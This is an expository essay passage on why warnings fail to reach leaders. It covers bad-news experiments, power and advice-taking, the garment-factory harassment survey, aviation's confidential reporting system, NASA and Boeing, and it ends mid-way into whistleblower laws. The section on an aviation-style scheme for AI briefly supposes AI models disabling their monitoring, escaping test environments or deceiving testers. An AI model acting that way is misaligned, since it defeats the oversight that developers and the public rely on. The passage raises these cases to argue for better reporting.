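Some diplomats still used the Dissent Channel in 2025. Ten officers won an award from their union for a message opposing the closure of the US Agency for International Development. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), one winner said that the secretary of state had publicly denied that the message existed. The department's manual still promises that staff may dissent without penalty, but training for new employees no longer mentions the channel, according to a New York Times report relayed in AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity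 is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*. Comparing diplomats' reports from before and after the dismissals would be the best test of whether they have become less candid, but outsiders may wait a long time for the evidence because the department only has to release Dissent Channel messages that are more than 25 years old.

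## Experiments on telling the powerful what they do not want to hear

Records of withheld warnings rarely show what would have happened under a less frightening or more attentive leader. Experimenters can change one such condition and leave the rest alone, for example by randomly assigning people to deliver good or bad news, or to lead a team with a stronger or weaker sense of power. Since the groups are otherwise similar, any large difference in the results is probably due to the assignment. But the news in these experiments is usually trivial, and nobody's career depends on it.

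### Reluctance without a threat

*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes a 1970 experiment in which the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested how readily people give bad news to a stranger. While a participant worked on a dummy task, an experimenter came in looking for someone else, who was supposed to call home for some news. The experimenter mentioned whether the news was good or bad and left. The missing person, who was working with the experimenters, then arrived. Of the 36 participants, 35 said there was a message. When the news was good, 82% also said so, but only 26% did when it was bad, even after the newcomer asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

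The participants had not caused the bad news, and the newcomer had no power over them. A leader who abolished every punishment would probably still face some of this reluctance to share bad news, known as the "mum effect". Milliken and colleagues' interviewees may also have felt it.

Two years later, Tesser, Rosen and a colleague had participants take a message for one of two people who had left the room. If the person it was for came back first, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. If the other person came back first, 85% told that person the message. Leaders may therefore be among the last to hear about a fault that their staff discuss freely with one another, just as Rocha showed his unsent e-mail to a colleague.

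People hold back bad news even when the recipient could never find out who they were. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, but only when the message was important, so the reluctance affected the news that recipients most needed. This pattern appeared in every city except Madrid.

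Psychologists disagree about what messengers fear. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, reviews earlier experiments and finds that most suggested people hesitated because they did not want the recipient to think badly of them. But most of those experiments used strangers. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked 360 students to imagine that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam result and that the friend wanted to know it. Among the 309 whose answers he analysed, average reluctance was 5.4 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.3 if the friend had passed. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance much more strongly than fear of blame did (standardised coefficients of 0.79 and 0.12).

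The conversations were imagined, and few employees are close friends of the person who runs the company. But some of a leader's most trusted aides are, and they may keep quiet out of kindness, which a promise not to punish them would not change.

People who have to deliver bad news tend to delay or soften it. In a live experiment, Dibble had 165 participants report a score on a phony test to a friend or a stranger. Those with a low score to report waited longer before speaking, and they were no quicker with friends. Some also questioned whether the test was valid, which nobody did when the score was high. In a further experiment with 114 participants, Dibble added a middling score. Delay and reluctance rose steadily as the score fell, so eagerness to share good news does not fully explain the original difference.

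A clear duty to report may therefore get leaders a late or softened warning instead of silence, which is still an improvement. Head and colleagues' own experiment fits this. They told 35 students playing middle managers to pass budget decisions to their subordinates, and the students chose to deliver refusals face to face more often than by phone or memo. But none of these experiments compared people who had a duty to report with people who had none, and the students were giving bad news to subordinates, not superiors.

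### How listeners treat the messenger

Messengers have some reason to hesitate before delivering bad news. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments in which people disliked whoever brought it, even when the messengers were plainly not to blame. *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes several of them. In the first, participants could win $2 if a research assistant drew the right kind of number from a hat. A second assistant only read the number out, but participants who lost rated that assistant as less likeable than winners did. In another, participants imagined a hospital visit and disliked the nurse who told them a biopsy had found cancer, but not the nurse who was there to book the next appointment.

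The dislike was stronger when the bad news was unexpected. Leaders who have heard only good news will be the most surprised by an honest report, which suggests that the first person to give them one may get the worst reception.

Participants also suspected the messengers' motives. Some could win 50 cents by guessing whether the next day's *Wall Street Journal* headline would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong tended to think the researcher who told them had hoped they would lose. Participants disliked a messenger less when they knew the messenger meant well. Subordinates might therefore do better if they explain what they are trying to protect, although a ruler who suspects everyone of plotting may not believe them. The experiments mostly measured dislike, and being disliked is much less serious than being fired, but it can still affect who gets promoted.

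Power also makes people less willing to use what they hear. The first study in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 208 professionals about to start business school. They rated their own power at work, and about four co-workers of each professional rated how far that person took other people's views into account. Those who reported more power took less advice according to their co-workers, but the effect was small. One extra point on the six-point power scale went with a drop of only 0.05 points in advice-taking, also on a six-point scale. The relationship was statistically significant only after the researchers allowed for gender, time spent working together and how good a leader the co-workers thought the person was.

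The next experiment measured behaviour directly. See and colleagues asked 63 undergraduates to guess the tuition fees at seven American universities, then showed them answers presented as another student's and let them revise their own. These were the correct fees, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards them. Participants who generally felt more powerful moved less, by about 6 percentage points for each extra point on a seven-point scale.

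For example, suppose a participant's first guess was off by $9,000, about the average error. After moving 45% of the way to the right answer, the participant would still be off by about $5,000. Someone who felt three points more powerful would move only about 27% of the way and be off by about $6,600. The likely reason is confidence, since participants who felt powerful were surer of their first guesses but not noticeably more accurate.

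Confidence might explain the results of both studies, because confident people may both feel powerful and ignore advice. See and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments in which they assigned people to feel more or less powerful. The group assigned to feel more powerful again took less advice, and in the last experiment its final answers were less accurate. A leader who feels powerful can therefore lose the benefit of an honest report even after a subordinate has dared to make it.

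### Leaders who do most of the talking

Subordinates also have less chance to speak when a leader takes up most of the speaking time. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013) put 106 students into 20 teams for a simulated climb of Mount Everest. Each of the five team members received different information, on matters such as health and supplies, and the team could do well only by pooling it. The day before, the leaders of some teams had written about a time when they had power over someone, while the other leaders had written nothing.

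| | Leaders made to feel powerful | Other leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's share of talking time, as estimated by the team | 33% | 19% |
| Leader's openness, rated by the team out of 7 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Share of team goals achieved | 59% | 76% |

Leaders who felt powerful took up a third of the discussion in their five-person teams, where an equal share would be 20%. Their teams did considerably worse than those of the other leaders, who talked about as much as their teammates.

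The differences are surprisingly large for a few sentences of writing, and 20 teams is a small sample. Besides reminding leaders of power, the exercise asked them to write about how their experience could guide their dealings with the team the next day. Some may have concluded that they should take charge, and talked more for that reason alone. Experiments that rely on such brief psychological nudges also have a mixed record when other researchers repeat them, though Tost and colleagues found the same pattern in two more experiments of their own.

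One of these experiments shows that the effect of a leader's sense of power depends partly on how the rest of the team responds. In 48 teams of three, people tried to solve a fictional murder using 45 clues that everyone had and eight that only one member knew. One person in each team did a writing exercise, about either having power or shopping for groceries, and in some teams that person wore a name tag reading "LEADER". Feeling powerful harmed the team's performance only when the person wore the tag, because the others did not defer to someone without it. A chief executive's title presumably produces more deference than a name tag worn among strangers for half an hour.

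### Changing what leaders do

In their last experiment, Tost and colleagues reminded some leaders that the other members could help the team reach its goals. These leaders were more open to other people's views and their teams performed better, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Beware the Long-Winded Leader*. The reminder appeals to leaders' self-interest, so it may stop working once they believe that an AI system knows everything their staff know.

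Leaders can also try to create psychological safety, which the American Association for Physician Leadership's *The Psychologically Safe Healthcare Team* describes as a shared belief that people can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake. The usual advice is to ask for criticism. *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain* (Coutifaris and Grant, 2022) compared this with telling the team about criticism the leader has already received.

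Coutifaris and Grant first found that board members rated top management teams as psychologically safer when the chief executive asked for criticism, and also when the chief executive shared criticism they had received. But it is easier to be open with a team that already feels safe, so the researchers then randomly assigned leaders to one practice or the other. A year later, teams whose leaders had shared criticism felt safer than before, while asking for criticism had produced no lasting gain. Interviews suggested that leaders who shared criticism had in effect committed themselves publicly to continuing, and their staff began to do the same. Leaders who had only asked for criticism often became defensive or did nothing with the answers.

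Sharing criticism may also work because it gives the team evidence that speaking up is safe. When a leader describes the harshest criticism they received last year, the team learns that somebody made it and may know that this person still has a job. An invitation to speak freely provides no such evidence. But Coutifaris and Grant measured how safe people felt, not how safe they were. A charming leader could make people feel safe and still punish the next person who reports a serious fault.

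Some leaders appoint a critic, as Israel's military intelligence did after 1973. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, 2001) compared groups containing someone who really held a minority view with groups in which someone played devil's advocate, in three versions of the role. Groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any version of the devil's advocate. People seem to think harder about an objection when the person making it believes it and accepts the unpopularity that comes with it. An appointed critic may still be better than none, particularly where real dissenters are too frightened to speak, but a leader who appoints one should not expect the same benefit as from a real dissenter.

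### Harassment complaints in two garment factories

The strongest test of a reporting method comes from a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh, where Boudreau and colleagues tried the garbled survey, using software that changed a fifth of "no" answers to "yes". According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, interviewers from a Bangladeshi research institute phoned 2,245 workers at two factories in 2021, outside working hours. They asked each worker whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. A randomly chosen group answered directly, while the rest heard an explanation of the garbling before they answered.

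| Complaint about a supervisor | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points (45%) |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points (290%) |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points (271%) |

The researchers subtracted the software's artificial complaints from the increase. For each type of complaint, garbling persuaded roughly one more worker in 22 to speak. The percentage increases are much larger for physical and sexual harassment than for threats only because so few workers had reported such harassment before. The estimates are fairly imprecise. The true increase for physical harassment could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 7 percentage points.

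Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies to build trust, and some left out questions about the worker's team and supervisor. Neither method had a consistent effect, although garbling showed signs of working better when combined with them. Garbling increased reports of threats by 12 points among men but by less than 3 among women. Men were only a fifth of the sample, so that difference needs confirming.

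The factories' own complaint channels had missed most of the threats and sexual harassment. Workers' answers to direct questions suggest that the company would have heard about threats from 3.7% of workers and about sexual harassment from 1.9%. The garbled answers put the real figures at 13.5% and 7.7%. In teams where at least one surveyed worker reported sexual harassment, there was only an 8% chance that a second did. A company that waits for a second complaint before acting will therefore miss most cases, and it would also miss a technical fault that only one engineer has noticed.

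Garbling protects people whether their accusations are true or false, and nobody checked the individual complaints. But independent evidence suggests that direct questions miss real harassment. In a separate survey of Bangladeshi garment workers, 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1% said they had suffered it. Boudreau and colleagues also asked every worker one comparison question directly. Workers who had been told about the garbling answered it no differently from the others, so the explanation had not simply made them more likely to say "yes" to any question.

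The workers had to trust the people running the survey. One interviewer did not follow the procedure for entering garbled answers, so the researchers discarded all 101 of that person's interviews. More importantly, the workers feared their supervisors, while the company's senior managers had asked for the survey and wanted to know the results. The trial therefore shows that garbling can help a willing leader find out about abusive middle managers. It is weaker evidence about a company whose staff fear the person at the top, because that leader would also choose who runs the survey.

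### Leaders who could ruin someone

Participants in these experiments risked far less than people who work for a chief executive, who can end their careers, or for some rulers, who can have them killed. The leader in the Everest simulation was a fellow student with about 80 minutes of authority, and the worst that could happen to the messengers in John and colleagues' experiments was that someone liked them less. No ethics committee would let researchers give a leader the power to destroy a participant's career to see who speaks up.

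Some effects could shrink as the stakes rise. An engineer who fears for thousands of lives has a stronger reason to speak than a student who has overheard something about a phone call, and leaders with a great deal to lose may listen harder. The setting also matters. See and colleagues found a much weaker link between power and ignoring advice in real workplaces (a standardised coefficient of 0.12) than among students guessing tuition fees (0.32), although they measured both power and advice-taking differently in the two studies.

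The leaders who take part in field trials are also unusual. Those in Coutifaris and Grant's experiment were willing to try discussing their faults in front of their teams, and the clothing manufacturer let outsiders ask its workers about abuse. A leader who wants to hide a danger would refuse both requests. A sincere leader can therefore use results from volunteers to decide what to try, but those results provide little evidence about how to make an unwilling leader listen.

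Holding power for years may also affect people differently from feeling powerful for a few minutes. An experienced leader has had time to learn from bad decisions. But if subordinates hid the failures, those years will have made the leader more confident without improving the leader's judgement, an effect that a short experiment cannot reproduce.

### When more reports are good news

A leader who judges any of these remedies by the number of reports can easily misread the result. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, discovered this while studying medication errors in eight units of two hospitals. She expected well-led teams whose members worked well together to make fewer errors, but she reported in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) that the units nurses rated more highly had higher recorded error rates.

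She proposed that staff in the better units were more willing to talk about mistakes, so more mistakes were discovered. A second researcher, who did not know which units had high error rates, visited them and found large differences in openness that closely matched the recorded errors. The study covered only eight units, and without a complete count of errors nobody could rule out that the better teams also made more of them. But the explanation fits the evidence well, and it applies wherever people have to report their own problems.

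Suppose one team makes 20 errors a month and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 25%. The first team files 16 reports and the second files 10. A leader who rewards teams for filing few reports will reward the more dangerous team, and the first team will soon learn to report less. Similarly, if reports drop after a leader fires someone for complaining, the drop could look like an improvement in safety.

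The garment trial avoided this difficulty because the researchers chose at random who would answer directly. Both groups of workers should have suffered about the same amount of harassment, so the extra complaints must have come from a change in what people were willing to say. A large company could do something similar by introducing a new protection in randomly chosen teams first and comparing them with the rest.

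A company can also check its reports against an independent search for problems. In an invented example, staff report 30 faults in a year. Auditors who have not seen the reports examine the same systems and find 20 faults, 12 of which staff had already reported. Staff therefore seem to report about 60% of faults, which suggests a total of about 50. The following year, the company adopts a new protection and reports rise to 45. The auditors again find 20 faults, but staff had already reported 16, which raises the estimated reporting rate to about 80% and puts the total at about 56. Reports rose by half while the estimated number of faults rose by only about an eighth, so most of the increase in reports came from greater candour.

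AI systems that test software or read logs could make such searches much cheaper. But the calculation is valid only if the auditors are as likely to find an unreported fault as a reported one. If the faults that staff are afraid to mention also leave no trace in the logs, neither count will include them and the company will overestimate how honest its staff are.

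## Confidential reporting in hazardous industries

Pilots who admit a mistake risk more than most participants in an experiment, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine them or suspend their licences. Yet pilots and other aviation workers sent about 11,000 reports a month to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 2025, and many reporters describe their own errors. The system has operated since 1976, so it offers a long record of how a promise not to punish works when people's livelihoods depend on it.

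### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, through cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain.

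United had recently begun letting its crews report safety problems anonymously, according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996). Its pilots reported their narrow escape, and the airline warned its other pilots and notified the FAA. Fear had not silenced anyone at United, but the warning never reached the TWA crew because there was no established way to warn other airlines.

In spring 1975 the FAA started a national reporting programme and offered to waive penalties for people who reported promptly. According to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), most aviation organisations opposed it. Pilots and controllers had helped the FAA with an earlier study of near collisions, and they believed the agency had manipulated their data or left it out. The FAA then asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead.

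Reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over. The FAA had already offered to waive penalties, so much of the increase probably came from changing who received the reports. An earlier FAA scheme for reporting near collisions, which ran from 1968 to 1971, suggests that immunity matters too. The FAA withdrew the immunity after about a year, and reports fell so far that it abandoned the scheme.

Neither comparison is strong evidence, because both come from congressional testimony by people who wanted to keep the immunity. The main pilots' and controllers' organisations also recommended NASA's version to their members.

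### How the system protects a reporter

A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude can report this to NASA on a form with a detachable strip for their name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the pilot with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date and return it without keeping a copy. They also delete anything else that could identify the people involved, and eventually destroy the original report. NASA therefore could not name most past reporters even if a future head of the FAA demanded it.

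A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. The FAA can still act on a violation that it discovers in another way, such as from radar records. In that case the pilot can produce the stamped strip. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises that the agency will then impose no fine or licence suspension if all of these conditions hold:

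- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot lacked the necessary qualifications or competence.
- The FAA has not found that the pilot broke its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

The FAA may still record the violation, which makes the pilot ineligible for another waiver for five years. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached, so the system mainly protects people who report near misses and hazards.

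These terms reverse the usual incentive to stay quiet. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 20% chance that the FAA will notice the wrong altitude, and that a suspension would be a loss of 10. Staying silent then has an expected loss of 2. Filing a report removes that loss and gives the FAA nothing it can use against the pilot. The engineer in the earlier illustration, by contrast, faced an expected loss of 3 for speaking up.

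The system combines most of the commitment devices that theory suggests:

| Feature | How it makes the promise believable |
|---|---|
| NASA receives the reports | The FAA has given the job to a body that cannot punish pilots |
| NASA returns the strip and destroys the original | Nobody can later find out who reported |
| A regulation bars the FAA from using reports | The FAA would have to break or change a published rule |
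| The FAA waives some penalties | Reporters gain something even if the FAA already knows of the error |
| Pilots, controllers and airlines sit on an advisory committee | People who depend on the promise can defend it together |
| NASA had never breached confidentiality, by the FAA's account in 2021 | Both agencies have a reputation to lose |

The wording of the rules also matters. Linda Connell, a former director of the system, told AOPA, an American pilots' association, that naming NASA as the recipient in the rules had helped to build trust. If the rules had mentioned only an unnamed third party, the FAA could have chosen a more obedient one later.

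Reynard, who directed the system from 1980 to 1996, wrote in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that a reporting system might succeed without waiving penalties, but not without a ban on using the reports against people.

### Fifty years of reports

*NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) records that the system received 1,464 reports in its first three months. Over 99% included the reporter's name, although people who distrusted NASA could have sent their reports anonymously.

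NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 90,100 reports in 2014, 107,879 in 2019 and 106,087 in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) gives an average of 11,000 a month in 2025, which implies about 132,000 for the full year. By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

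This growth does not show that pilots have become steadily more candid, because airlines can now forward copies of reports from their own schemes electronically, and the total also depends on how much people fly. The total fell to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

Not every report gets the same attention. Connell told InvestigateWest that funding had been flat since 1997. Experts reviewed every report within three days but could fully process only about 20%. A leader who gets people to speak also has to pay for enough staff to process their reports.

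### Denmark puts the promise into law

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced the country's aviation authority to reveal the contents of voluntary reports, which exposed the people who had submitted them. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007).

In 2001, the Danish parliament unanimously changed the law to require aviation staff to report safety incidents, bar the authorities from disclosing the reports, and prohibit prosecution of reporters based on what they submit. According to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), flight reports rose by more than 75% over the next two years. Denmark received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and the yearly average was still about 3,700 in 2007.

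Confidentiality may not fully explain the increase in reports, because the same law made it illegal not to report. Also, if reports were still at half their 1996 level when the law took effect, a 75% increase would have reversed most of the earlier fall but left them below that level. The fall after 1997 is arguably better evidence for the effect of confidentiality, since the main change then was that reporters lost it.

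In 2000, Dutch police prosecuted three air traffic controllers over a 1998 incident in which an aircraft or vehicle had strayed onto a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. FlightGlobal cites the Dutch air traffic control agency's later experience as evidence that staff learn from such cases to keep quiet. Dekker and Laursen likewise found that reports to confidential systems drop sharply, or stop, when court proceedings threaten to expose the people who made them. A leader's promise not to punish therefore gives little protection if a prosecutor, a court or the press can obtain the same report. Denmark dealt with this by writing the protection into law.

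### NASA's own engineers

NASA found it harder to earn the trust of engineers whose careers it controlled than that of pilots, whom it could not punish. It set up a confidential reporting system for its own staff in 1987, after the loss of the shuttle Challenger, but in 2003 the engineer Rodney Rocha still could not get the pictures he wanted of Columbia's wing. A confidential report would probably have been of limited use to him anyway, because the flight lasted only 16 days and his managers already knew which team was asking.

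The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA require pictures of each shuttle in orbit as standard. On later flights, crews also used a camera on a long boom to inspect the heat shield. Engineers no longer had to persuade a reluctant manager to look for damage. Where a leader can anticipate what information will be needed, collecting it routinely may be the most dependable remedy, because nobody needs the courage to ask for it.

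The board also wanted an engineering authority independent of the shuttle programme's budget and schedule. NASA set up a separate engineering and safety centre and gave senior engineers a formal way to record dissent. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and the flight was a success. One of his reasons was that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged.

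Scolese later became NASA's acting administrator, so his dissent did not end his career. His example gives other engineers better evidence that they can object safely than a safety poster would. But he and O'Connor were among the most senior people at the agency, and objecting was part of their job. A junior engineer with an uncertain suspicion might still expect different treatment.

### The nuclear regulator's panels

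The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not try to hide who disagrees. An employee who thinks the agency has made a mistake on a technical matter can file a "differing professional opinion". Managers appoint a small panel of people who were not involved in the original decision, and the employee can suggest one of its members. The panel studies the dispute and reports to a senior official, who must decide it and explain the reasons in writing. The employee can appeal that decision.

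In 2013 an NRC inspector, Michael Peck, used the procedure to argue that the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California should close until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency examined his argument and rejected it the following year. The rejection alone does not show that the procedure failed, because Peck may have been wrong. He did get a technical answer, which a diplomat who writes to the State Department's Dissent Channel may not get.

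This approach suits problems that only a few people understand, because it does not depend on anonymity. Its weakness is that the agency employs the dissenter, chooses the panel and makes the decision. The procedure forces the leader to consider an objection but does much less to stop a manager from quietly holding it against the person who raised it.

### Harm that hospitals never recorded

Reporting systems can miss most problems even when nobody has threatened the staff. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services compared hospitals' incident reports with cases of harm that doctors had found by reviewing patients' records. All the hospitals had reporting systems, but these captured only about 14% of the cases.

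According to hospital administrators, staff did not report 62% of all the cases of harm because they did not regard them as something to report. Another 25% were the kind of event staff usually reported but had not reported this time. If the administrators were right, a stronger promise not to punish would have recovered only part of the missing information, and hospitals also needed to tell staff clearly what to report.

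However, the administrators were guessing at other people's motives, and it is easier to tell a boss "we did not think it counted" than to admit fear. Hudson's *Drawing the Line* suggests several reasons why aviation workers may keep quiet, including fear of looking unprofessional and fear of bringing unwelcome news to people in authority. Immunity from fines would not reduce either fear.

### Pressure at Boeing

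Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when people fear their employer more than the regulator. The FAA authorizes some employees of aircraft manufacturers to check on its behalf that designs meet the rules. Boeing surveyed its employees in this role in 2016, while developing the aircraft. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about what would happen if they reported it, according to the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020).

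Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Well before the first crash, the survey had given Boeing evidence of fear among the people who were supposed to check its work. It does not prove that frightened employees knew of the software's danger and hid it.

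ASRS offered these employees little. Its waiver covers penalties from the FAA, but a Boeing engineer who objected to a design had broken no FAA rule and had more reason to fear punishment by Boeing. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the aircraft, raised his concerns internally instead. In June 2018 he sent the head of the 737 programme a clear, signed safety warning that exhausted staff were making mistakes, and urged a halt to production. Boeing kept the line running. Investigators did not find that factory errors caused the crashes.

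In November 2018, after the first crash, an American captain submitted an ASRS report that called the aircraft's flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The system let the captain speak safely, but NASA can only alert those with the authority to correct a manual or ground an aircraft. The second crash came four months later, though it is unclear whether a better manual would have prevented it.

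### Does immunity shelter negligence?

In 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, said that immunity for reported incidents had kept the agency from pursuing 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, a period in which it completed 324 enforcement actions. By his figures, roughly a quarter of potential cases had escaped punishment. At that time one timely report protected everyone involved in an incident, including people who had not filed it. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

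Bond proposed to abolish the waiver while keeping the reports confidential. Pilots, controllers and business aviation groups protested, and a congressional subcommittee called him to a hearing. Its chairman, John Burton, found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report. In another 40%, FAA inspectors had noted faults in the agency's own equipment or procedures. In a sample of about 3,300 FAA enquiries from 1978, only 175 matched a report. The waiver did not apply to 21 of these, so the FAA could have pursued them anyway.

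The two sides compromised. Since July 1979 the waiver has protected only people who file a report themselves, and the FAA completes its investigation even when it cannot impose a penalty. A pilot with a recent violation gets no waiver. Reynard thought the broader immunity would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. The more limited promise was probably easier to believe because the FAA had less reason to break it.

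The dispute also illustrates Myerson's argument. Bond had the power to change the terms, but pilots and controllers heard of his plan at once and could together have stopped reporting. Burton's subcommittee gave them an ally whom the FAA could not ignore. A promise made to each pilot separately would have been much easier to withdraw.

Safety specialists call the principle behind such compromises "just culture". Organisations should punish recklessness and deliberate harm but not honest mistakes, because punishing mistakes leads people to hide them and does little to prevent them. One common test is whether another competent person in the same position might well have made the same mistake. If so, dismissing the person who made it leaves the danger in place for whoever takes over.

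This is a good answer to the charge that immunity protects everyone, but it leaves open who decides what counts as reckless. A leader who decides this can call an embarrassing mistake negligence and claim to have kept the promise of immunity. Even the FAA's terms include some flexible words, such as "inadvertent" and "competency". An independent body should therefore decide borderline cases, especially when the leader has much to gain from punishing the reporter.

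Just culture also matters less for people who report somebody else's mistake. Unlike a pilot who admits to flying at the wrong altitude, an engineer who warns that a product is dangerous has done nothing that needs forgiving, so protecting the engineer would not shelter any negligence.

### Fewer accidents, or only more reports?

More reports can be a good sign even when they make an organisation look worse, but reporting is meant to prevent accidents, and none of the evidence from ASRS isolates an effect on accident rates. Reynard argued that the system had surely saved lives but acknowledged that it is "impossible to document a non-event". NASA still described the number of prevented accidents as unknowable in 2026.

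Individual cases make it plausible that confidential reporting improves safety. In one, a pilot approaching Las Vegas at night descended to 3,500 feet in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. The pilot's report was the second to describe controllers directing aircraft there at that height. The danger closely resembled the one that had killed everyone on TWA Flight 514. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures.

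The FAA and others also acted on many early warnings. Billings and colleagues counted 108 responses to the alerts that NASA sent in the system's first three months. In 70 cases somebody had fixed the problem, was working on it or planned to, although in 19 of those the work had begun before the alert arrived. But Bond told Congress in 1979 that all his regional directors thought the system had produced no significant, useful data that the FAA did not already have.

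The closest thing to a measured safety improvement comes from Denmark. Reports there showed that private pilots were straying onto runways, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout, and the aviation authority began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Reported cases rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell each year to 9 in 2006. Reports of all kinds averaged about 3,700 a year over the period, so a general decline in reporting is unlikely to explain the fall. But there was no comparison group, private pilots may have tired of reporting, and straying onto a runway only occasionally leads to an accident.

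Accidents are too rare for a simple comparison of accident counts to show whether a reporting system reduces them. If a country has one serious accident every five years on average, a new system that halves the risk would lower the expected number over the next decade from two to one. But even if the system had no effect, there would be about a 41% chance of at most one accident in that decade. Accident rates also change for other reasons, such as better aircraft and training.

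### An aviation-style system for AI

Several people have proposed making AI safer by learning from aviation. Sean McGregor's AI Incident Database, described in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021), collects public accounts of harm from AI systems so that developers can avoid repeating it. It relies heavily on news stories, so it captures few of the dangers that only insiders have seen. *How to Deal With an AI Near-Miss* (Kris Shrishak, 2023) argues for also collecting near misses, as aviation does.

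The TWA crash is a strong argument for this idea. If one AI company discovers that a model can disable its monitoring or escape a test environment, its competitors may be about to train a model that does the same. Even a perfect internal reporting scheme could leave those competitors unaware of the danger. NASA's *ASRS* warns that organisations running their own schemes may also suppress information that embarrasses them or helps a competitor. An independent recipient could collect reports from every company and send out warnings, in addition to any incident reports the law requires from companies.

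Hiding a reporter's identity would be harder at an AI company than in aviation. In February 2026, NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air-taxi pilots, so an account of a wrong altitude could have come from any of thousands of people. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and perhaps three people at one of them ran a particular test. Removing their names would not protect them if their employer recognised the test.

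Removing more detail can make reports less useful. Aviation organisations would not support ASRS unless NASA left out the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft. A warning about a confusing runway sign is still useful without those details, but a warning that a company's AI model may be deceiving its testers would be much less useful if nobody knew which model it was or how the deception worked.

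Companies would be reluctant to allow such reports because they could expose trade secrets. Staff would need legal permission to describe confidential work to the recipient, who would have to keep both the reporter's name and the company's methods secret. The recipient could publish a general warning and give the technical details only to the safety teams of companies facing the same danger. But those companies are rivals, and a detailed account of a failure may show them how to build the system that failed.

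Immunity for AI engineers would also have to come from someone other than a regulator. The FAA's offer of immunity was valuable to pilots because the FAA would otherwise have fined or suspended them. AI engineers do not need a licence, and the penalties they fear most come from their employers. A regulator's promise not to punish them would therefore do little to protect them unless the company also gave up its power to retaliate, or a law took that power away.

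Finally, an AI scheme would have fewer defenders. The FAA both funds ASRS and is criticized through it, and in 1979 it took pilots, controllers and members of Congress to stop the agency from abolishing the waiver. An AI scheme would serve a much smaller group, most of whom work for the companies they would be reporting on. It would be safer to give the recipient secure funding and a legal mandate at the start, while those companies still need their engineers.

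## Whistleblower laws and rewards

Whistleblower laws make it easier to believe a leader's promise not to punish honest reports, because they give employees who are fired for reporting the right to sue and sometimes to get their jobs back. Some laws also pay people for information that leads to a fine. Most evidence on how well these laws work comes from corporate fraud, where investigators can often establish afterwards who was telling the truth.

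### What the fraud studies found

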